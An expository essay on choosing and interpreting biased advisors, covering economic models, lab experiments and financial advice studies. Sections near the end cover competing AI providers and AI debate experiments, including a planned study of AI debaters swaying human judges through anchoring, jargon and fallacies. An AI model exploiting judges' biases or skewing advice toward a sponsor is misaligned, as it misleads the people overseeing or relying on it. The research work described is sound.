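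In both examples, only a report of "L" can change the minister's decision, so the minister needs those reports to be reliable and frequent. When advisors can give false reports, reliability is the problem, and the enthusiast's "L" is the one to trust. If advisors say only true things, every "L" is reliable, so the minister should choose the advisor who reports it most often. An advisor's overall error rate is a poor guide to choosing between them because it also counts errors that don't change the decision.

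The two cases are more alike than their labels suggest. The enthusiast in the first example says "L" only when L is certain and "R" otherwise, which is as informative as revealing L sometimes and otherwise staying silent. *Rationally Inattentive Echo Chambers* (2021) describes a source that can reveal only L as biased towards R, because people who hear nothing from it move towards R.

### Why one source can't suit everybody

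As with the orange and green balls, which of two opposite slants is better depends on the prior. A minister with a prior of 70% and another with a prior of 30% can each be right 85% of the time, but only if the first consults the enthusiast and the second consults the sceptic.

The best choice of advisor depends on the stakes as well as the minister's beliefs. Suppose the first minister still thinks the reform is 70% likely to be better, but a bad reform would do four times as much harm as a missed opportunity. If the harm from a missed opportunity is 1, adopting the reform without advice has an expected harm of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and leaving things alone has an expected harm of 0.7. The minister would now leave things alone by default, so only a recommendation of "R" could change the decision, and only the sceptic's "R" is conclusive. The expected harm is 0.6 with the enthusiast, 0.475 with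 the neutral advisor and 0.35 with the sceptic. Myers's argument for listening to a hawk's warning therefore applies to leaders who fear mistakes but are still inclined to act. Leaders who fear mistakes enough to hold back by default would learn more from a dove who recommends action.

The advisor who most helps a policy maker reach a decision may not be the best one for getting it approved. Letterie and Swank extend their model to a project that needs the approval of a parliament with doubts about it. If the doubts are mild, a recommendation from the policy maker's like-minded advisor is enough to win the vote. If they are strong, the policy maker should choose an advisor whose views are closer to parliament's, accepting less useful advice for a better chance of approval. For news sources, Lorenzo Vidal and Richter (2024) find in *Optimal News Bias with External Information* that the best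 bias depends on the reader's prior and on the news the reader expects to receive without seeking it.

### How a wrong belief can survive

Like-minded advisors usually tell people they were right; the enthusiast in the first example says "R" 85% of the time. Suen argues that people who sensibly prefer such advisors tend to have their existing beliefs reinforced, which can polarize opinions, and that the bias can become permanent if information is costly.

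Suppose the reform is a mistake. The enthusiast still has a 50% chance of saying "R", which would raise the minister's confidence in the reform to 82%. If the minister asks for a fresh assessment, a second "R" is also 50% likely and would raise that confidence to 90%. A third assessment would improve the minister's expected accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, so a busy minister may decide not to ask for it. In that case, the minister has a one-in-four chance of stopping while 90% sure of the wrong answer. If asking took no time, the minister could keep asking until an "L" came.

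A rival who started at 30% would do best to consult the sceptic, who always says "L" when the reform is a mistake. After one "L" report, the rival would be at 18%. If the enthusiast has told the minister "R", the gap between the minister and the rival grows from 40 percentage points to about 65, even though both chose their advisors sensibly and interpreted the advice correctly.

This divergence doesn't always last. *Rationally Inattentive Echo Chambers* finds that most people in such groups become surer of their default, but occasionally a contrary message from their own side's source completely reverses their view. In *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (2018), a model of people who decide how long to keep gathering information, those who are already fairly certain choose sources that share their leaning, while those who are very uncertain choose sources with the opposite leaning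 when information is easy to get.

People may also misjudge who is well informed. Suen (2008), in *Mutual Admiration Clubs*, points out that people judge others' knowledge by their own priors, so those who agree with them seem better informed. Like-minded people then form separate groups, and each group believes itself superior.

The case for a like-minded advisor therefore depends on how accurate the minister's prior is. If the minister believes that such reforms are better 70% of the time but the true figure is 30%, following the enthusiast gives the right decision 65% of the time. The neutral advisor would be right 75% of the time whatever the true figure, because that advisor is equally accurate whether or not the reform is better. The minister's prior doesn't have to be exact, though, because the enthusiast remains the better choice as long as such reforms are in fact better more than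 half the time.

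## Does it help to hear several biased advisors?

The minister in the last examples consulted one advisor at a time. Someone who hears two advisors with opposing interests can learn much more, because each has a reason to mention what the other would leave out. The gain depends on whether the listener can check what the advisors say and on how their interests differ.

### When the facts can be checked

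Suppose a town council has to decide whether to allow a factory. There is a 50% chance that the factory will bring jobs worth 3 million to the town and, independently, a 50% chance that it will pollute the river at a cost of 5 million. The developer and a residents' group that opposes the plan both know the facts. Either can withhold a fact, but neither can fake one. Without advice the council would refuse permission, because the factory's expected value is 1.5 − 2.5 = −1 million.

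If the council hears only the developer and infers nothing from silence, a developer who can prove that the factory will bring jobs does so and doesn't mention the river. The council still thinks pollution is 50% likely, so it expects a gain of 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 million and approves. Half of the factories it approves pollute. Over all cases, its average gain is 0.25 million. If the residents' group speaks too, it reveals any pollution, and the council approves only clean factories that bring jobs. The average gain rises to 0.75 million, the same as for a council that knew everything.

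The argument comes from Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. They add that a sophisticated and well-informed listener may not need competing advisors. A council that assumed the worst about anything left unsaid would get its 0.75 million from the developer alone. But if the advisors' interests are sufficiently opposed, even an unsuspicious council can do just as well.

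Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for full revelation is that, in every state, some advisor wants that state to be known. A construction firm that also wants the factory built would add nothing to the developer's advice, since neither wants to mention the river. Adding an advisor can even leave the listener worse off if proving a fact takes time or money. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) find in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that, under some conditions, each advisor then discloses less because the other is disclosing.

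### Why advocates search harder

Advisors have to find facts before they can disclose them. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argued that it is easier to motivate two people to search for opposite sides of a case than one person to search for both. In their model, as restated by Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) in *Sequential Advocacy*, the employer can't write a contract that depends on effort or evidence, so pay can depend only on the decision.

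For example, a government may raise a budget, cut it or leave it unchanged. One search might find a reason to raise it and another a reason to cut it. Each search takes $1,000 worth of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. If both succeed, the reasons cancel out and the budget stays the same, as it does if both fail.

A single investigator who gets a bonus whenever the budget changes will earn it 40% of the time after one search and 48% of the time after two. The second search adds only 8 percentage points, so the bonus has to be $12,500 to make that search worthwhile. The employer then pays $6,000 on average for $2,000 worth of effort. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would be large enough. An investigator who could see the first result before starting the second search would be even harder to motivate, because after a first success, a second could only cancel it.

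Now suppose the employer hires two advocates and pays one only if the budget rises and the other only if it falls. Each advocate wins 24% of the time if they search and never if they don't. A bonus of about $4,170 is enough to make searching worthwhile, and the employer pays each advocate $1,000 on average, which just covers the effort.

Getting advocates to search is harder when the search takes time. An advocate whose opponent has already found something can no longer win, so will stop searching unless the employer also pays for a draw. Beniers and colleagues show that taking turns reduces this cost, because the second advocate's pay can depend on what the first one found. They compare this to European budgets, in which spending ministries argue for more money first and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. But taking turns slows the decision or, if time is short, produces less evidence.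 Rival searchers also don't always inform the decision maker better. In Kim's model of civil litigation, the litigants' behaviour leaves the court more uncertain, and the court decides less accurately than under a centralized system.

### When the listener can't check anything

With cheap talk, the direction of the advisors' interests matters even more. Suppose 0.40 of the wiring is bad, and the contractor wants to replace 0.05 more of it than the owner does. If he says 0.45, a second contractor with the same interest will happily agree. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, showed that when two experts speak in turn and lean the same way, consulting both is never better than consulting one. If they lean in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, because the second expert has a reason to object to the first one's exaggeration. Letting them rebut each other may even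 reveal the state completely.

Two contractors who both want a higher figure can still be useful if each gives an estimate without hearing the other's. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, describes an equilibrium, due to Krishna and Morgan, in which the client in effect acts on the lower estimate. Neither contractor can raise the figure by exaggerating alone, and understating it would leave them worse off, so both might as well tell the truth.

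This arrangement can fail if the contractors talk beforehand, because they can both say 0.45, and the owner will replace 0.45. It also fails if contractors sometimes make honest mistakes. The lower estimate may then be the wrong one, so an owner who hears two different figures should settle somewhere between them, and each contractor can again gain by exaggerating. Battaglini proves that when the state is a single number, even a small chance of error rules out any equilibrium in which both experts report truthfully.

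The result changes when the decision-maker has two things to find out. Suppose a legislature has to set an emissions limit and decide how much relief to give the car industry. The carmakers want too much relief but agree with the legislature about the limit. Environmental groups want too strict a limit but agree about the relief. The legislature can then believe the carmakers about the limit and the environmental groups about the relief. Neither side gains by lying, because each influences only the part of the decision on which it agrees with the legislature.

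Real interests don't divide so neatly, but Battaglini shows that the legislature can usually redefine the two questions so that each expert answers one on which they have no reason to lie. This works unless the experts' biases point in exactly the same or opposite directions. The published version, Battaglini (2002), stresses that the size of the conflict doesn't matter. The equilibrium is robust to small errors and, with squared-error payoffs, to collusion, because any joint lie gives at least one expert a reason to break the agreement.

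The legislature does need to know which way each expert leans and to ask the right questions. In the 1977 debate over the US Clean Air Act, which Battaglini uses as an example, supporters talked almost entirely about health and opponents about the economy. In the simple case above, the legislature would have listened to supporters about the economy and opponents about health.

### When a second advisor spoils the first

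Migrow and colleagues show that adding an advisor can make an existing one less honest. In their model, a leader wants her decision to match a state between 0 and 1 and has one rough piece of evidence about that state. The informed advisor's evidence is as good as the leader's, and the aligned advisor's is weaker.

As in the single-advisor examples, an advisor stays honest only if a lie would overshoot what they want. When the leader also listens to someone else, each report moves the decision less, so a lie is less likely to overshoot. In this model, when consulted alone, the informed advisor is honest if their conflict of interest, b, is at most 1/8. That limit falls to about 1/10 if the leader also consults the aligned advisor and that advisor is almost as well informed.

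The table shows what the leader should do as the informed advisor's b grows. It assumes that the aligned advisor is almost as well informed, that the aligned advisor's b is small enough for it to be honest, and that advice costs very little. With no advisor, the leader's expected loss is 0.056.

| Informed advisor's b | Whom to consult | Leader's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 0.10 | Both | About 0.033 |
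| About 0.10 to 0.125 | Only the informed advisor | 0.042 |
| Above 0.125 | Only the aligned advisor | Slightly above 0.042 |

When the informed advisor's interests drift away from the leader's, the leader dismisses the aligned advisor first. If they drift further, the leader dismisses the informed advisor and brings the aligned one back. Migrow and colleagues see the middle case, in which only the informed advisor stays, in Barack Obama's 2008 decision to keep George W. Bush's defense secretary, Robert Gates, though one appointment can only illustrate the model. They also suspect that a second advisor would make the first more honest if both cared about their reputations, because the leader could compare their reports.

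### Competition between AI providers

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) ask whether several AI systems can together serve a user as well as one that fully shares the user's aims, even if none of them does. In their model, each provider releases an AI and is then committed to how that AI converses. The user knows how the AIs behave, talks to all of them and then decides.

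One of their examples is a doctor who consults medical AIs sponsored by drug companies. Say there are two, and each AI's payoff is the patient's benefit plus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes the sponsor's drug. The average of the two payoffs is the patient's benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor chooses, so the sponsors' interests cancel out. The general condition is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs equals the user's payoff, give or take a constant and an error of at most ε. (In mathematical terms, the user's payoff lies close to the convex hull of the providers' payoffs.)

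If this condition holds and a single helpful AI could tell the user enough to identify the best action, then the user's expected payoff in every equilibrium is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned AI would provide. To see why, suppose one provider switched to a fully helpful AI. The user would then make the best choice, no matter which provider switched. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so the weighted average of their gains can't be positive. That average is within 2ε of the user's own gain, so the user would gain at most 2ε from the switch.

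The guarantee weakens if the providers share a bias. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing. Both sponsors would rather sell a drug than have the patient take none, and the average of their payoffs now favours prescribing by 0.1. With equal weights, the smallest possible ε is 0.05, so the doctor could lose up to 0.1 compared with having an aligned AI.

Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition is plausible. In one test, they gave a language model a prompt representing a person's values and had it rate 1,000 ethical scenarios. They then had a model rephrase the prompt 100 times to create imperfect copies. The best weighted mixture of the copies matched the original much better than any single copy did, and they found similar results with film ratings and public opinion surveys. However, rephrasing a prompt mostly produces scattered errors, which averaging reduces. Commercial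 providers may all share a bias, such as wanting more of their users' time, and no mixture of their payoffs would remove it.

### AI systems arguing before human judges

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds of discussion. In 448 sessions they talked with two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o that argued for opposite answers, and in another 448 with a single copy that argued for a randomly assigned answer.

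*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar scientific and technological topics. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 served as both the debaters and the single advisor. Each participant judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not affect their judgment. The five human experiments involved 507 people in total.

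| Experiment | Advisors | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Two opposed | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two opposed | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate did better than a single advisor in both experiments. But in the second, the debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related subtopic instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

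The comparison also uses an unusually bad advisor, which argues for the wrong answer half the time. By Rahman and colleagues' figures, accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the lone advisor argued for the right answer and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If people responded the same way to a more reliable advisor, one that was right about 70% of the time would help them as much as the debate did. Debate is therefore most useful when nobody knows whether a single advisor would be reliable.

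Debaters also need to know something the judge doesn't. In their review of earlier experiments, Carro and colleagues note that debate did better than a lone advisor when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting judges answer on their own.

Both experiments used the same model on both sides, so the debaters were equally skilled. Outside the laboratory, one side may be more skilled, and a judge may favour it even when the other side has the better case. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment, planned for 400 people, to test whether judges shift towards a side that exploits one of four weaknesses: anchoring on an early figure, being impressed by jargon, overlooking fallacies and favouring longer answers.

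Competition helps little if the listener hears only one side. The town council that listened only to the developer got a third of the gain it could have had, even though the residents' group was ready to speak. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, about half of the people who started with the right answer abandoned it when a lone advisor argued against them. Consulting one advisor can be enough if the listener compares the advisors first. Collina and colleagues prove that a user who works out how well each AI would serve them, and then uses only the best one, does about as well in equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned AI. This guarantee depends on the condition on the providers' interests, and it doesn't cover a user who picks the most agreeable AI.

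## Do people see through biased advice?

Most of the listeners in the examples so far knew their advisor's bias and corrected for it perfectly. Real people might believe their advisor too much or too little, or consult the wrong advisor. Laboratory experiments can separate these mistakes, because the experimenters set the advisor's motives and can work out what a perfectly rational listener would have done.

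### Cheap talk in the laboratory

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) had pairs of people play a simple version of Crawford and Sobel's game. The state is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, with equal probability. The sender sees it and names one or more of these numbers, truthfully or not. The receiver then picks a number from 1 to 9 and earns more the closer that number is to the state. The sender earns more the closer the receiver's number is to the state plus d. Both players know d, which measures the conflict of interest.

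In the most informative equilibrium, senders reveal the exact state when d is 0.5. When d is 1.2, they reveal only whether the state is below 5, and when d is 2, they reveal only whether it is 1. When d is 4, they reveal nothing, and the receiver ignores them and picks 5.

People communicated less as d grew, as the theory predicts, but still more than the equilibrium predicts. With d = 4, the message "5" should have carried no information, yet when senders sent it, the state was 1 in 44% of cases and averaged 3.25. Receivers also relied on the messages more than they would in equilibrium. Neither tendency faded in a session of 31 rounds.

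Cai and Wang explain this by differences in sophistication. The simplest senders tell the truth, and the simplest receivers believe every message. Slightly more sophisticated senders name the number they want the receiver to pick, and slightly more sophisticated receivers subtract d from the message. About three quarters of the players fitted one of these types or a more sophisticated one. Because the experimenters paired people at random, some receivers believed exaggerated messages while others subtracted d from honest ones. These mismatches offset the benefit of the extra honesty, so average earnings were close to the equilibrium prediction. With d = 4, that prediction is what receivers would earn by ignoring the sender, so they seem to have gained little from the messages even though they contained useful information.

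*Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese subjects. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) sums up 25 years of such experiments similarly: people pass on less information as their interests diverge, but the results give little support to the theory's exact predictions.

### Choosing whom to ask

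In Charness and colleagues' experiment with orange and green balls, 344 people who knew the mix of colors chose between two advisors with opposite biases, and could win $10 for a correct guess. As with the minister's advisors, people do better with the advisor who shares their leaning if the advisors give false reports, and with the one who leans the other way if the advisors withhold answers.

People chose the better advisor 64% of the time when the bias took the form of false reports, but only 52% of the time, little better than chance, when it took the form of silence. Confusion about the task doesn't fully explain these results, because people chose correctly 89% of the time when both advisors leaned the same way and one was plainly more accurate.

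Most people followed a consistent rule. Charness and colleagues could match 70% of them to one of four rules, allowing for two slips in twelve choices. Only 8% of people choosing at random would have matched. The last column of the table shows each group's improvement over guessing from the mix of colors alone, as a share of the largest possible improvement.

| Rule for choosing an advisor | Share of people matched to a rule | Share of possible improvement achieved |
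|---|---|---|
| The better advisor | 35% | 91% |
| The one who shares my leaning | 35% | 43–48% |
| The one with the opposite leaning | 17% | 43–48% |
| The one likelier to give a conclusive answer | 13% | 19% |

Confirmation-seekers were therefore as common as people who chose well. Over the whole experiment, accuracy improved about seven times as much when people chose the better advisor as when they chose the worse one. With the probabilities used in the experiment, someone who used every answer perfectly would gain only about three times as much from the better advisor. The actual gap was larger because people also made poorer use of the worse advisor's answers.

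To separate the two mistakes, the researchers assigned advisors to about half of the subjects in another set of rounds. They estimate that the confirmation-seekers in this group would have achieved 77% of the possible improvement, instead of 41%, if they had always picked the better advisor.

A wish to hear agreeable news probably doesn't explain this, since nobody cares whether a ball is orange or green. Many subjects defended their rule with thoughtful but mistaken arguments about probability, and those who did poorly on cognitive tests were more likely to use a bad rule.

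Whether people seek confirmation also depends on the situation. In *Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2024), 201 Americans guessed the color of a ball drawn from an urn that was 60% or 80% blue, after consulting a "blue" or a "red" expert. An expert who knew the color reported it truthfully, and one who didn't named their favorite color. In some groups, both experts were uninformed half the time. In others, the blue expert was uninformed 70% of the time and the red expert 30%. The table shows people's gain in accuracy over always guessing blue, in percentage points, and the gain they would have made with the better expert and correct reasoning.

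| Blue balls | More reliable expert | Chose the better expert | Actual gain | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Neither | 66% | 6.7 | 16.9 |
| 80% | Neither | 70% | 1.1 | 8.7 |
| 60% | Red | 76% | 14.8 | 28.4 |
| 80% | Red | 24% | −3.4 | 7.7 |

When the experts were equally reliable, most people correctly chose the one who shared their leaning. When the red expert was more reliable, about three quarters chose that expert, whatever the mix of colors. This was a mistake when 80% of the balls were blue. With that mix, the red expert says "red" wrongly for 24% of all balls and rightly for only 20%, so it is better to always guess blue. People who followed this expert would have done better without advice. However, the measured loss of 3.4 points could be due to chance, and of the four gains, only the 14.8-point gain is clearly larger than chance would produce.

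Montanari and Nunnari also found that people react too little to advice that goes against an expert's bias. A blue expert who says "red" must know that the ball is red, yet in every group people guessed blue at least 14% of the time after hearing this. The case for listening to a like-minded advisor, such as the hawk who opposes an airstrike, depends on listeners recognizing how strong such evidence is, and those who don't lose some of the benefit.

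### Does disclosure help?

When people discount biased advice too little, making advisors disclose their conflicts of interest can backfire, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. In their experiment, people estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisors who had a better view of it. Some advisors earned more if the estimate was high. When these advisors had to disclose how they were paid, they exaggerated more, perhaps because the warning made them feel free to. Their listeners discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

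Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, got the opposite result in a different game. They had 80 business students play consultants and clients. A consultant knows which of two projects, A or B, is worth $10 to the client and which is worth nothing. The client can also reject both for an alternative worth between $0 and $10, and the consultant then earns nothing. An unbiased consultant earns $8 if the client picks either project, while a biased one earns $10 for A and $5 for B.

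The table gives the results from the later rounds, after players had time to learn. The two middle columns show how often consultants wrongly recommended the project their incentives favored.

| What the client knows | Biased consultant recommends A when B is better | Unbiased consultant recommends B when A is better | Client accepts A | Client accepts B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The consultant is unbiased | – | 10% | 81% | 76% |
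| The consultant is biased | 41% | – | 45% | 77% |
| Either is equally likely | 56% | 51% | 52% | 72% |

Biased consultants lied more when clients couldn't be sure of the bias, though some of that increase may be due to practice, because everyone played the versions in the same order. Unbiased consultants changed their behavior more. When clients might suspect them of pushing A for the commission, recommending B was more likely to lead to a sale, so they recommended it about half the time even when A was better. Clients didn't seem to expect this, and accepted B slightly more often than they should have. Disclosure would have protected clients from both kinds of consultant.

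The two experiments probably had different results because exaggerating is riskier for the advisor in the consultant game. Clients who distrust a recommendation can walk away, so a consultant known to be biased has a reason to hold back. An advisor who exaggerates the value of a jar of coins doesn't risk losing a sale. If this explanation is right, disclosure works best where the listener has a good alternative to following the advice.

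Disclosing incentives doesn't guarantee honesty. In another version of the game, clients knew that the consultant earned the same from either project, but B was worth only $5 when it was the good one. Clients therefore leaned towards A, and consultants told them what they wanted to hear, recommending A 62% of the time when B was the better project. Chung and Harbaugh point out that a disclosure rule may also lead firms to change how they pay their advisors, which an experiment with fixed payments can't show.

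### Too much distrust

Listeners can also lose by discounting advice too heavily. In Chung and Harbaugh's game, clients who knew that the consultant was biased accepted only 45% of the recommendations for A. Given how often the consultants lied, a client trying only to maximize average earnings would have accepted 68%. Some clients may have been avoiding risk, but clients also seem to have underestimated how much a biased advisor could tell them.

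In *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) studied how distrust develops when an advisor speaks repeatedly. Their 262 participants played a guessing game in pairs or with a computerized advisor. The game uses a pot that is either "red" or "blue", meaning that three fifths of its balls are that color, and the pot's color stays the same throughout. In each round the advisor draws three balls, puts them back and tells the guesser whether the pot is red or blue. The advisor may be unbiased or may earn money whenever the guesser picks one particular color.

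In theory, a guesser with no other information should always follow the latest hint, because even an advisor who is probably biased is more likely to be right than wrong. But when the human advisor might be biased, guessers followed only about 75% of the hints. They were less likely to follow a hint if it contradicted the previous one or if the advisor had already repeated it many times. When they knew that the advisor was unbiased, repetition no longer had this effect, but contradiction still did. Kamijo and colleagues conclude that people suspect bias when an advisor is consistent and ignorance when the advisor changes the hint.

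Part of this distrust may have been sensible. The theory assumes that unbiased advisors combine all the balls they have seen, but in about 90% of their decisions, human advisors reported the majority color among the latest three. Someone who hears "red" five times from such an advisor and then "blue" should stay with red. The guessers were therefore probably less irrational than the 75% figure suggests. But the advisors' behavior doesn't excuse the guessers' distrust of repetition because, as Kamijo and colleagues point out, "red" in every round is strong evidence of a red pot if the advisor is unbiased, and no evidence against it if the advisor is biased.

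In some games, guessers also drew one ball of their own each round. The researchers expected this to weaken the advisor's influence and perhaps make guesses less accurate. Accuracy didn't fall, and guessers who drew their own ball were better at rejecting wrong hints. Guessers followed computerized advisors somewhat more often than human ones.

People judge an advisor's competence differently when they have no reason to suspect a motive. In *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026), 307 participants guessed the color of balls from a jar with six or seven green balls out of ten. A computerized advisor was equally likely to be perfect or no better than a coin toss. Participants received one piece of advice for free and could then buy advice about a new ball from the same advisor.

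The first piece of advice is evidence of how good the advisor is. With seven green balls, a perfect advisor says "green" 70% of the time and a useless one 50%, so hearing "green" should raise the chance that the advisor is perfect from 50% to 58%. Hearing "blue" should lower it to 38%, and more advice is then not worth buying. But about half of the participants didn't change their opinion of the advisor, and their purchases didn't depend on what they had heard. Participants also bought too little advice. With six green balls, a second piece was always worth its price of 5 points because a correct guess earned 500, yet participants with one advisor bought it only about half the time.

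Even so, the participants mostly followed the advice they received. They used it to judge the color of the ball but not to judge the advisor. Outside such neutral settings, agreement seems to affect an advisor's reputation. Bregolin and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Schoar and Sun in which people rated financial advice more highly when it matched their existing views on how to invest.

### How much of the gain survives?

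Clients in Chung and Harbaugh's experiment earned $27.42 on average over the four versions of the game. Someone without an advisor could earn $25 on average by picking a project blindly whenever the alternative is worth less than $5. By that comparison, the advice was worth about $2.40. The researchers use a lower baseline, the $20 that clients would have earned by always taking the alternative. Clients would have earned $30.06 if they had responded perfectly to the consultants' actual behavior, so they got roughly half of the available benefit over blind picking.

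The clients lost less money through their own mistakes than through the consultants' lies. If the consultants had always been honest and the clients had believed them, the clients would have earned $37.50. Discounting the advice better would have closed only about a quarter of the gap between their actual earnings and that amount.

Many of the people who chose their own sources also got about half of the possible improvement. Confirmation-seekers in Charness and colleagues' experiment got a little less than half, while Montanari and Nunnari's four groups ranged from about half to a small loss. Only those who consistently chose the better advisor came close to the theoretical gain. The clearest risk of harm is to people who already have a good default and abandon it for weak advice. When 80% of an urn was one color, some of those who chose the worse advisor guessed less accurately than they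 would have from the color mix alone.

These experiments make it unusually easy to correct for bias, because participants know the advisors' incentives or error rates, or at least the chance that an advisor is biased. Investors who read stock analysts' recommendations have to judge the bias for themselves. Analysts tend to be too optimistic, especially about companies whose shares their employer has helped to sell. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?*, used the size of trades to distinguish large investors from small ones. Large investors bought after a "strong buy", did nothing after a "buy" and sold after a "hold", as if they had moved each recommendation down a step. Small investors took the words literally, buying after both "strong buy" and "buy" and doing nothing after "hold". Large investors, but not small ones, also discounted recommendations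 more heavily when the analyst's employer had helped to sell the company's shares.

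## Do conflicted advisors in finance and medicine leave their clients better off?

Researchers have shown many times that financial advisors and doctors favor products whose makers pay them. It is harder to show whether clients and patients would have done better without that influence, because outside the laboratory researchers usually see only the decision that followed the advice, not what people would have decided otherwise.

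### How financial advice leans

For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2010), Mullainathan, Nöth and Schoar sent trained auditors to financial advisors in the Boston area. Each auditor posed as a client with retirement savings to invest and described one of four portfolios. Two contained common mistakes, either a large bet on an industry that had just done well or a large holding of shares in the client's employer. The third was all in certificates of deposit, and the fourth was a cheap, well-diversified mix of index funds and bonds.

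In nearly half of the visits, the advisor suggested an actively managed fund, whose manager picks the investments and charges more. Advisors encouraged clients to buy an index fund, which tracks a market, in only 7.5% of visits. They broadly supported the bet on last year's winners and suggested that clients with the cheap, diversified portfolio move into actively managed funds. When advisors mentioned fees, they played them down.

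The same advisors did other parts of the job reasonably well. In more than three quarters of visits, they asked about matters such as income, occupation and family. On average, they recommended putting about two thirds of the money in shares, which is broadly what portfolio theory suggests. Their advice was worse on which funds to buy than on how much to hold in shares.

*Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice* (Reuter and Schoar, 2024) reviews many similar findings. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar audited life insurance agents in India and found that they tended to recommend whatever paid the highest commission. At a Swiss bank, trades that advisors suggested did worse than trades the same clients came up with on their own, and earned the bank more. German banks tended to sell their customers shares that were hard to trade and later did badly.

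### Why biased advice need not be harmful

Reuter and Schoar distinguish between receiving conflicted advice and being harmed by it. Measuring harm requires comparing the client's results with what they would have been without the advisor. Although an index fund is a good benchmark for judging the advice, it is a poor one for judging harm to a client who would never have bought the fund.

People who seek financial advice differ from those who invest on their own even before they get any, so comparing the two groups' returns doesn't show whether advice helps. Early studies of German investors found that advised clients earned less than self-directed ones. But if less knowledgeable people are more likely to ask for help, the advised clients might have earned even less without it.

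The ideal experiment would randomly deny an advisor to half of the people who want one. US retirement plan providers aren't allowed to do this, but a change at Oregon's public universities came close.

### The Oregon retirement plan

Chalmers and Reuter (2020), in *Is conflicted investment advice better than no advice?*, studied a retirement plan for university staff. The employer set and paid the contributions, and each member chose a company to invest them. One company offered face-to-face meetings with brokers. Its clients put more money into the funds that paid brokers more, as one would expect if the advice was biased. The most popular alternative had no brokers for most of the study period. If members there didn't choose funds, their money went into a money market fund, which is nearly as safe as cash and earns little.

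In November 2007, the plan closed the brokers' company to new members and added a company whose default was a target-date fund. Such a fund holds mostly shares while the investor is young and moves gradually into bonds as retirement approaches, so the investor doesn't have to decide anything.

Chalmers and Reuter first modeled which members wanted a broker. Demand was higher among younger, lower-paid and less educated members, and lower in business schools and economics departments. In the quarter of members with the highest predicted demand, 39% chose a broker, compared with 15% in the quarter with the lowest. Once brokers were no longer available, 47.5% of new members in the top quarter put their money in a target-date fund, compared with 28.7% in the bottom quarter. Many people who would have used a broker apparently chose this ready-made portfolio instead.

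This gave the researchers two alternatives to compare with the brokers' advice. Before the change, someone who wanted help but didn't use a broker might well end up in the money market fund. Among recent joiners in the top quarter, 29% of those without a broker had left everything there. So the researchers compared people who were likely to want a broker and had one with people who were equally likely to want one but didn't have one.

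The clients with brokers held more shares. Beta, the usual measure, shows how strongly a portfolio moves with the stock market. A portfolio with a beta of 1 tends to rise or fall by 10% when the market does, and cash has a beta of 0. Chalmers and Reuter estimate that brokers' clients had betas 0.20 higher than similar people without brokers. This comparison assumes that the people without brokers needed help as much as the brokers' clients did. If some of them were more comfortable with risk, the brokers' true effect was larger.

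Whether the extra risk was worth the broker's fee depends on how the client would have invested without a broker. If shares return an average of 5 percentage points a year more than cash, raising a client's beta by 0.20 adds 1 point a year, which barely covers the brokers' average fee of 0.90%. But a client who would have left everything in the money market fund gains much more. Brokers' clients had an average beta of 0.85, which would add about 4.25 points a year, or 3.35 after the fee, minus whatever the broker's choice of funds cost.

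The brokers did much worse in the comparison with target-date funds. Chalmers and Reuter compared each client's actual portfolio from 1999 to 2009 with the target-date fund for the client's age.

| | Brokers' clients | Target-date funds |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly return after fees | 1.85% | 4.83% |
| Beta | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Monthly volatility | 3.81% | 3.38% |

Some of the 3-point gap in returns was luck, because the target-date funds held fewer shares early in the period and more later, which suited the markets of that decade. After adjusting for risk, the researchers still found a gap of about 2.1 points a year, and the brokers' fee accounts for a little under half of it.

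Brokers' clients also had lower Sharpe ratios, meaning they earned less for the risk they took. The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. If cash pays 2% and a portfolio averages 6% with a standard deviation of 10 points, its ratio is 0.4. The brokers' clients had ratios about 0.05 lower using monthly returns, or roughly 0.17 lower when annualized.

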